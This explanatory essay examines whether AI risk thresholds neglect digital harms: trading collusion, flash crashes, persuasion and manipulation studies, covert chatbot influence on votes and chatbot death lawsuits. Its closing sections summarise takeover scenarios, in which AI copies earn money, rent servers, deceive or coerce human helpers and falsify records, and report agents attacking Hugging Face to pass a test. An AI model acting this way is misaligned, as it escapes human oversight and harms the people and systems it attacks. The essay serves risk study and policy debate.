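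Language models speed up the reading that comes before a trade, which used to take people minutes. The trades themselves were already far quicker than a language model can write an answer, and in 2011 Haldane put the fastest at about 10 millionths of a second. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that in recent years, when the Federal Reserve has published the long, technical minutes of its meetings, share prices have tended to move within about 15 seconds in the same direction as their overall move after 15 minutes. Faster reading makes prices more accurate when the new information is true, but when it is false, more people will have sold before anyone can deny it.

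Trading systems might also learn to collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They put several learning algorithms in a simulated market, gave each one information about an asset's true value, and let them learn by trial and error how much to trade. A large order reveals what the trader knows and moves the price against everyone who knows the same thing, so the algorithms earn more as a group if each trades cautiously. The algorithms learned to trade this way without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

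The algorithms came to trade less aggressively in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish any algorithm that appeared, from the price, to have traded aggressively. They did this by trading aggressively themselves, which made breaking ranks unprofitable. In other markets, an algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped trying such trades, and since all the algorithms made this mistake, they all became cautious. In both cases, prices reflected less of the algorithms' information, at other investors' expense. This harm is gradual and produces no crash, so a threshold based on sudden events would miss it.

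The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggested that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Bank argued that a model with the goal of making money could do this without a malicious user. Nobody has shown a deployed system doing so.

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media, and the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 0.3%. That was less than a third of the fall in 2013, although a picture might seem more convincing than a written claim. The fall was probably smaller because no major news agency appeared to vouch for the picture. A more careful forger could add matching videos, eyewitness accounts and a fake official statement. The story would then take longer to disprove, and even a few extra minutes could do serious harm to people whose stop-loss orders sell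 their shares during the fall.

### When a market shock can be undone

The usual reply to these worries is that markets have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far and give people time to check what is happening. CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with bringing back the buyers who ended the flash crash. The market-wide breakers did not trigger that day because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. Regulators have since lowered the first trigger to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and added limits for individual shares. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

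Exchanges can also cancel trades, and central banks can lend to firms that are short of cash or buy assets that nobody else will. Salmon points out that buyers also tend to return, because a price that has fallen too far is a chance for a quick profit. In Salmon's judgement, flash crashes had had "limited systemic impact" by 2017.

This reply is strong when a price is wrong for a few minutes, but weaker for people who have already sold. Marketplace (2011), a business radio programme, told Schapiro about listeners whose stop-loss orders had sold their shares during the crash and left them with large tax bills. She acknowledged that many investors had sold at unreasonably low prices and that nobody had cancelled their trades. Exchanges can't cancel every trade, because the buyer may have sold the shares on, and traders need to know that completed trades will stand. The New York Stock Exchange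 gave Knight little relief, cancelling trades in only six of the stocks involved.

A trading pause doesn't help a firm that has run out of capital either. In 2013 a faulty algorithm at HanMag Securities, a South Korean broker, lost more than the firm was worth. HanMag couldn't pay its clearing house, the body that guarantees trades, and according to Salmon the clearing house's other members had to share the loss. A central bank can lend to a sound firm that is short of cash, but HanMag needed someone to absorb its loss.

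Crashes are most serious when falling prices force more sales. Investors who borrow to buy assets must hand over more cash when the assets lose value (a margin call), and those without the cash have to sell. Salmon warned that a flash crash might last much longer than the earlier ones if it coincided with margin calls or with the setting of the market's official reference prices.

Something similar happened in Britain in September 2022, without AI. Government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them to meet margin calls, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying about £19 billion of bonds, which it later sold at a profit. The rescue worked because the bonds were worth more than their price during the panic, and it would have been much more expensive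 otherwise.

Circuit breakers can add to selling pressure. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The circuit breaker closed the market twice in its first four days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and the authorities then suspended the mechanism.

AI risk thresholds differ on whether a market crash must be irreversible to count. A sudden crash meets OpenAI's criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because speed alone is enough. However, OpenAI does not track trading ability, and the lasting loss would have to be enormous. The European rule on critical infrastructure covers financial markets but requires irreversible disruption, so it would not apply to a flash crash but might apply to the failure of a clearing house.

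All of these remedies depend on working computers and accurate records. An exchange can cancel false trades only if it can identify them, and a central bank can lend safely only if it knows what a borrower owns. In 2017, Salmon was concerned about a cyberattack on one of the few banks that give fast traders access to the market. A model that can break into well-defended systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, might therefore do more lasting harm to a market than one that only trades badly.

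## Persuasion by AI

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does, and it involves nothing physical until the listener chooses to act. The false tweet of 2013, for example, moved share prices only because traders believed it. Developers have treated persuasion differently. OpenAI included persuasion in its framework in 2023, removed it in 2025 and listed it in a second document in 2026. Google added it to its framework five months after OpenAI removed it.

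### How OpenAI and Google classify it

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make it almost free. The levels depended on how persuasive the model's output was:

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level |
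|---|---|---|
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | The effect is like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
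| Critical | Content that convinces almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It could help someone control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or below. Death, injury and money do not appear in any of the four definitions.

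OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the new framework, OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions at "a systemic or societal level", such as labels that show where a picture or text came from.

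Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society can't be expected to cope with a model at the old Critical level for persuasion. The only criterion Mowshowitz found that could explain excluding persuasion was that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. But persuasion could be hard to remedy, because people convinced by a model may see nothing to correct.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, cites other critics. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change, arguing that persuasion is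 hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

In September 2025, Google added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that the level built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google still calls the level exploratory and the research nascent. The definition covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so it seems to exclude a model that writes posts at scale for people who never interact with it.

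OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk to satisfy the EU Code, and its definition covers influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI has set no tiers for this risk, and it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks on the list.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. A single persuasive message looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a propaganda office, and a propaganda campaign is visible only in the pattern of use. However, a company can monitor only the models it runs itself.

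### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

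The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on the rating scale, for example from an average of 50 to 59.4. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. These averages don't measure how many people changed sides.

The models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Those told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI, added less than half a point. More information also meant more errors. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information instruction, compared with 78% with the others.

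A result from Hackenburg and colleagues weakens the case for any threshold that covers only the most advanced models. They took a small open model and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service, so the set-up still depended on a large developer. Even so, the team thinks that people with little computing power could use such techniques to get around developers' safeguards.

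Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. Their four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups, and the debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid research. The table gives shifts in opinion relative to a chat about a non-political topic:

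| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers, not chosen for skill | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate.

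Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model reaches Medium by being as persuasive as an ordinary person in conversation, and these models are well past that. Nobody can say whether they have reached High, because OpenAI never specified how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. Critical still looks distant, because it requires persuading "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Among people who initially opposed a position, only 48% supported it after talking with the AI, though this exceeded the 24 to 34% for the human groups. Agreeing with a policy is also much easier than acting against one's own interests.

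One of the four experiments measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months. This counts against Mowshowitz's argument that persuasion might be impossible to remedy, at least for one conversation with current models. It is weaker evidence about a model that people talk to every day.

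### Testing for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar, et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

A Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side, and others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

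In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained manipulative tactics when the model was told to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the versions with and without these instructions were about equally effective. Both were better than the cards at strengthening people's views and getting them to agree to sign a petition. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening existing views, but not at reversing them. The model was least successful with health choices, where the version without those instructions strengthened views less than the cards did.

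These studies can't establish whether a model has reached Google's critical level. The funds and supplements were fictitious because researchers may not cause real harm to test a model. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google can measure how much a model changes people's choices between imaginary investments, but it has to judge what that implies about severe harm.

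### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had a conversation on a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups.

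For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against each participant's view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
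|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The margin of error on the one-point estimate runs from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended position to a 3.7-point shift toward it, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero. There was a small effect on the scale that combined three questions.

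The tenfold difference is partly because covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and conversation prompts to help bring it up. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the argument, the effect doubled to 0.068, still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

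The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. If AI persuades by supplying many claims, a passing remark should persuade much less. Repeating the covert arguments didn't compensate for their length. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to make them had over twice as many conversations containing such arguments as others, but were no more persuaded.

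Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive.

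A company could have its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with this restrained instruction, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Such a reaction would deter a company whose users can easily switch to a competitor, but would matter less to one whose users can't.

The one-point and 21-point shifts were both measured on a hypothetical ballot, not in actual votes, in a study that paid participants and had no opposing campaign. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They also cite an Anthropic analysis which found that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. However, the effects could also be larger, because the study changed only the chatbot's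 instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

### One point across an electorate

Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Suppose ten million people vote on a basic-income proposal, which would fail by 80,000 votes without AI (50.4% to 49.6%). The company behind a popular chatbot secretly instructs it to favour the proposal, and this raises support among its users by one percentage point.

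This assumes that the effect really is one point, that stated support turns into votes, that the chatbot's users vote like everyone else, and that no other campaign responds. It also assumes that the effect would be the same if the chatbot pushed everyone in one direction, whereas in the experiment it argued against each person's view.

| Share of voters who use the chatbot | Voters who change sides | Result |
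|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 25,000 | Fails by 30,000 votes |
| Half | 50,000 | Passes by 20,000 votes |
| All | 100,000 | Passes by 120,000 votes |

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the proposal ties if 40% of voters use the chatbot. This is a thin harm, meaning each person loses very little while the total effect may be large. Even the voters who switched sides might not feel wronged, since they now agree with the result.

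Counting deaths or property damage would miss the harm. Payments of $1,500 a month to ten million people would cost $180 billion a year, but a payment that voters have approved isn't property damage. A single-incident rule also fits badly, because the influence spreads over weeks and perhaps millions of conversations. Even if a regulator called the secret instruction a single incident, California's SB 53 wouldn't apply, because persuading voters isn't among the kinds of conduct it lists.

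OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would exclude the case because it counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm. Mowshowitz identified a different reason, the speed test, but an election result could plausibly pass that test because it takes effect quickly and is very hard to reverse. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so it is broad enough to cover the case.

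An investigator would struggle to prove afterwards that an instruction given to a chatbot had shifted votes. Velez and colleagues couldn't distinguish a one-point shift in votes from zero, even with a control group and 2,566 people who finished the study, and a real election has no control group. The instruction would be easier to detect than its effect on votes, because it changes what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political.

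### Lawsuits over deaths

In several lawsuits, families allege that conversations with a chatbot contributed to a death. If they are right, digital influence contributed to physical harm. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records up to 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The case that went furthest began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The parties later settled, and the case ended in October 2026 with no finding about what caused the death. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that month. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions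 significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits. The filing is not evidence that the company was at fault.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT had caused the death, saying that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it.

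Other suits make related claims. Fortune (2025) described the first wrongful-death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over two deaths, a procedural decision that did not find fault. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Moen also counts at least seven states that have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. No court had ruled on those cases by late October.

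Even if a court accepted such allegations, the deaths would probably not count under SB 53. Deaths of separate users, months apart, are hard to call a single incident with more than 50 victims. The loss-of-control trigger needs only one death, but a developer hasn't lost control of a chatbot that answers a customer in the ordinary way. In Europe, one death to which a model indirectly led is enough to require a report. California's law would exclude these cases, even though the harm is physical, because of how the deaths came about and how many occurred together.

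Persuasion experiments are also badly suited to finding this danger, because they report averages. A model might seriously harm a few vulnerable people while leaving nearly everyone else unharmed. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in a million of its 500 million users, it would harm 500 people, but an experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly miss the effect.

### The objection from free speech

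The defendants in Garcia's case argued that the First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech, barred all her claims. Judge Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, such as a lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The settlement left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

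A legal threshold based only on persuasiveness would limit how well a model may argue, even when what it argues is true. Campaigners, charities and newspapers lawfully try to change people's minds every day, and AI seems to do it mainly by giving people information. Persuasion by AI can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. OpenAI's 2023 levels measured only how persuasive a model was, so a model would have moved up the scale whether it got better at correcting false beliefs or at spreading them.

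Google sets its threshold for harmful manipulation rather than persuasion in general. The EU's AI Act is narrower still. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

This protects honest argument, but it makes the threshold harder to apply. In the policy studies, more manipulative tactics didn't make the model more effective, so a test that counted tactics could miss the most influential model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so invented facts can look like rational persuasion until someone checks them. When a political claim is disputed, whoever checks it has some power over the debate.

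The strength of the constitutional objection also depends on what a threshold requires. Testing a model and protecting it from theft prevent nobody from speaking, while blocking its release stops lawful users from using it. OpenAI's usage rules restrict speech too, because they limit what customers can do in campaigns and lobbying. Those customers include small charities and grassroots groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help such groups compete with richer rivals. A private company may generally set such terms for its own product, but a government that imposed them would have to answer the constitutional objection directly. The objection is weakest in a case like the ballot example, where the company hides its instruction from the people it is trying to persuade.

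## Arguments for and against the distinction

The complaint that AI thresholds undercount digital harm has three premises:

- some harms done through software, markets and persuasion are as grave as the harms that thresholds count;
- thresholds exclude or discount these harms because they have no physical effect;
- no other rule catches them.

The complaint succeeds only where all three are true of the same harm. If a bank regulator already deals with a grave loss, for example, an AI threshold may not need to. The earlier cases give very different results:

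| Harm | As grave as what thresholds count? | Left out for lack of physical effect? | Does another rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen model or an escaped agent, with no injury | Not yet, but it can lead to very grave harm | Yes, in California and New York | Partly: the EU Code, or older state laws after the event |
| A worldwide software outage | Yes by California's figure, no by OpenAI's | Mostly no: size, listed conduct and the EU's irreversibility rule matter more | Contracts and insurance, which repay little |
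| Fraud spread over years | Yes, if someone adds up the losses | No: speed and the single-incident rule | Criminal law and the banks |
| A market crash that reverses within the hour | Usually not | No: the equity exemption and listed conduct | Financial regulators |
| Covert influence on an election | Possibly, but neither deaths nor dollars measure it | Partly: OpenAI counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage | The EU's systemic-risk rules, on paper |
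| Deaths after conversations with a chatbot | Yes | No: the harm is physical | The courts, which haven't yet found a company liable |

The complaint is strongest for stolen models and escaped agents. California and New York require developers to report these only if someone is hurt, which is an explicit physical requirement. The European Code and California's older laws may cover some of these cases, but not reliably.

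AI risk frameworks often leave out slow fraud, although it is serious enough to include. They exclude it because it is slow, not because it is digital.

Rules about causation have excluded some harms. The first version of Anthropic's policy counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that several models could do damage together even if each was safe alone, and that a model could contribute indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race. Anthropic's current definition is much broader, but the objection applies to any threshold that requires one identifiable model to have caused the harm, whether or not the harm is physical.

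### The case for a physical line

Defenders of the distinction can argue that risk thresholds exist mainly to prevent harm that people can't put right afterwards, and so should give priority to preventing death. Nobody can undo a death or compensate the person who died, whereas a bank can refund a stolen deposit with interest and leave the customer hardly worse off.

Death and lasting injury can't be undone, which is a strong reason to put them in a category of their own. It doesn't justify giving priority to physical effects in general, because damage to tangible things is often easier to repair than damage to data. A port can replace a broken crane more easily than records that exist nowhere else. Financial losses can also endanger lives, as when an Illinois hospital planned to close after ransomware stopped it from billing insurers. Defenders of the distinction can answer that any resulting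 deaths are physical effects, so a rule that counts deaths from every cause already includes them. That is true in principle, but anyone applying the rule would still have to link those deaths to the software.

Deaths are also easier to count than most digital harm, which supports the distinction. Estimates of the cost of the 2010 flash crash range from tens of millions of dollars to a trillion, depending on the method. But some digital losses leave better records than injuries do. A bank knows exactly how much a thief transferred, while a London hospital trust took a year to confirm one death from the Synnovis cyberattack. The argument is stronger for lost privacy, lost trust or a distorted election, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

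Even if deaths can be counted exactly, someone still has to decide how many are too many. Kasirzadeh asks why a company should set the threshold at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and warns that developers could press for whichever figure puts their own systems in a lower risk class.

Safety engineering offers some support for the distinction. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier model is safe, safety engineers define hazards as things that could cause physical, environmental or, increasingly, some psychological harm. This definition leaves out purely financial loss. But these engineers mostly worked on machines that could crush or burn people, so their definition may reflect those machines more than a judgement about which harms matter.

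Another argument for the distinction is that companies can only focus on a limited number of risks. In its earlier framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Meta hoped that starting from outcomes would let it concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". However, those catastrophes included cyberattacks as well as chemical and biological weapons, so a company can keep its list short without making physical effect the test. A defender of the distinction might reply that once a list includes financial and social harm, there is no obvious place to stop. Requiring an injury would set a limit, but so would requiring a minimum financial loss.

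Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which can entrench measures that don't work if they act before they have good evidence, but can leave people exposed if they wait. Since the evidence on diffuse digital harm is thin, the dilemma favours light requirements, such as a duty to report, over more burdensome ones, such as a duty to delay a release.

Most digital systems can be restored. Nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were working again within a week. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that people should even welcome such accidents because they teach lessons while doing little harm. Its example is the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in November 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread so aggressively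 that about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network, slowed to a halt within hours. Five weeks later, Carnegie Mellon University announced a Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate the defence against future attacks. The team began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005.

People can only learn from accidents they hear about, though, and the Foundation for American Innovation commentary itself criticises the delay before Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it. If digital accidents are useful because people survive them and learn, developers should report them even when nobody is hurt. Restoring a system also doesn't retrieve what a thief has copied. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but a developer whose model is stolen can't get the copy back.

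A final argument for the distinction is that banks, elections and computer networks already have their own regulators. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that governments already regulate most high-risk industries heavily, whether or not a company uses AI. After the flash crash, for instance, regulators tightened the circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can do much about misuse. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords, while an email filter or a browser can detect the pattern of an attack.

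Cars, medicines and nuclear plants have regulators too, so the existence of other regulators can't justify distinguishing physical from digital influence. It does support having AI rules leave each harm to whoever can detect and stop it. That approach works fairly well for trading and less well for social media, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, regulators were slow and researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms did. It hardly works at all for a stolen model or an escaped agent, since no industry regulator is responsible for either until it does something in that regulator's industry.

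### Taking power without a body

Drawing a line between physical and digital influence would be most dangerous if an AI system could gain decisive power by digital means alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that a large enough population of AI systems could do so. He set aside why AI systems might turn against people and asked only whether they could win if they did. He assumed that each system could do only what a skilled person working remotely from a computer could do, so his argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence.

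The argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

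The copies could increase their numbers by earning money from trading or research and renting more servers with it. Because people might try to switch them off, they would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run safely. They could recruit human helpers through payment, deception, threats or sincere promises, and have those helpers rent buildings and servers in their own names. They might also falsify a company's records so that its machines appeared to be doing the company's work. From there they could develop weapons, build robots or take over other people's equipment.

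*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points out that an agent with cryptocurrency could buy virtual computers to run copies of itself, or weapons on illegal online markets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites North Korea, whose hackers have stolen billions, as a precedent. But it treats robots as a more direct route to power, since a system that hacked them could use them to make and spread biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts less weight on robots, arguing that a robot adds to what a system can do but that a system can have consequential influence without one, depending on what its software connections permit.

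*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a population of AI agents might grow by hacking computers to make room for more agents. If the agents work alone, growth depends only on how capable each one is. If they collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number. Suppose each success doubles the population on average, and defenders remove a fifth of the agents after every attempt. The population then grows on average only if the chance of success is above 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A group too small to reach that level therefore shrinks, while a larger group of identical agents can keep growing. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents, but if the model is roughly right, a developer could test a single agent, find it safe, and still have a dangerous number of them running.

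Karnofsky nonetheless has a physical defeat in mind, in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and his scenarios lead to weapons and military equipment. A harm threshold based on deaths would include that outcome. He writes that if unemployment and propaganda were the biggest concerns about AI, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries.

His argument shows that waiting for an injury is a bad way to prevent deaths, because an AI system would acquire money, servers and helpers before it hurt anyone. It doesn't show that financial or political harm should count for as much as death. A company could therefore accept the argument and keep an entirely physical harm threshold, as long as its capability thresholds covered hacking and self-copying. The argument is much harder to reconcile with an incident trigger that requires an injury, like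 California's.

Some of what Karnofsky described happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, although they were only trying to pass a test. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, sees the year's break-ins as a warning. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* estimates that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary treats the Hugging Face break-in as a normal accident. Both accept that this break-in did limited damage, so the amount of damage can't settle their disagreement about the next one.

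### Slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without the winner or moment of victory in Karnofsky's scenario. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to run. When they wrote, labour received about 60% of American national income, a share that had been stable for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70%. A shop sells coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their labour.

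If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states depend less on people. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Workers have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to respond to its citizens. People could try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that gain from automation would have more money to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible" without any AI system planning it.

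In the milder version of this outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps through a basic income, while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. Total output could be growing quickly, so the usual economic statistics would look good. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies a similar idea to governments. Officials keep their formal authority and still sign decisions, but the AI infrastructure they depend on determines which decisions are feasible. The paper distinguishes this from a coup, which AI systems could contribute to but couldn't bring about just by coordinating with one another.

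Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. She compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can do permanent damage. She imagines a 2040 in which forged evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could manage any one of these problems on its own, but each makes the others worse.

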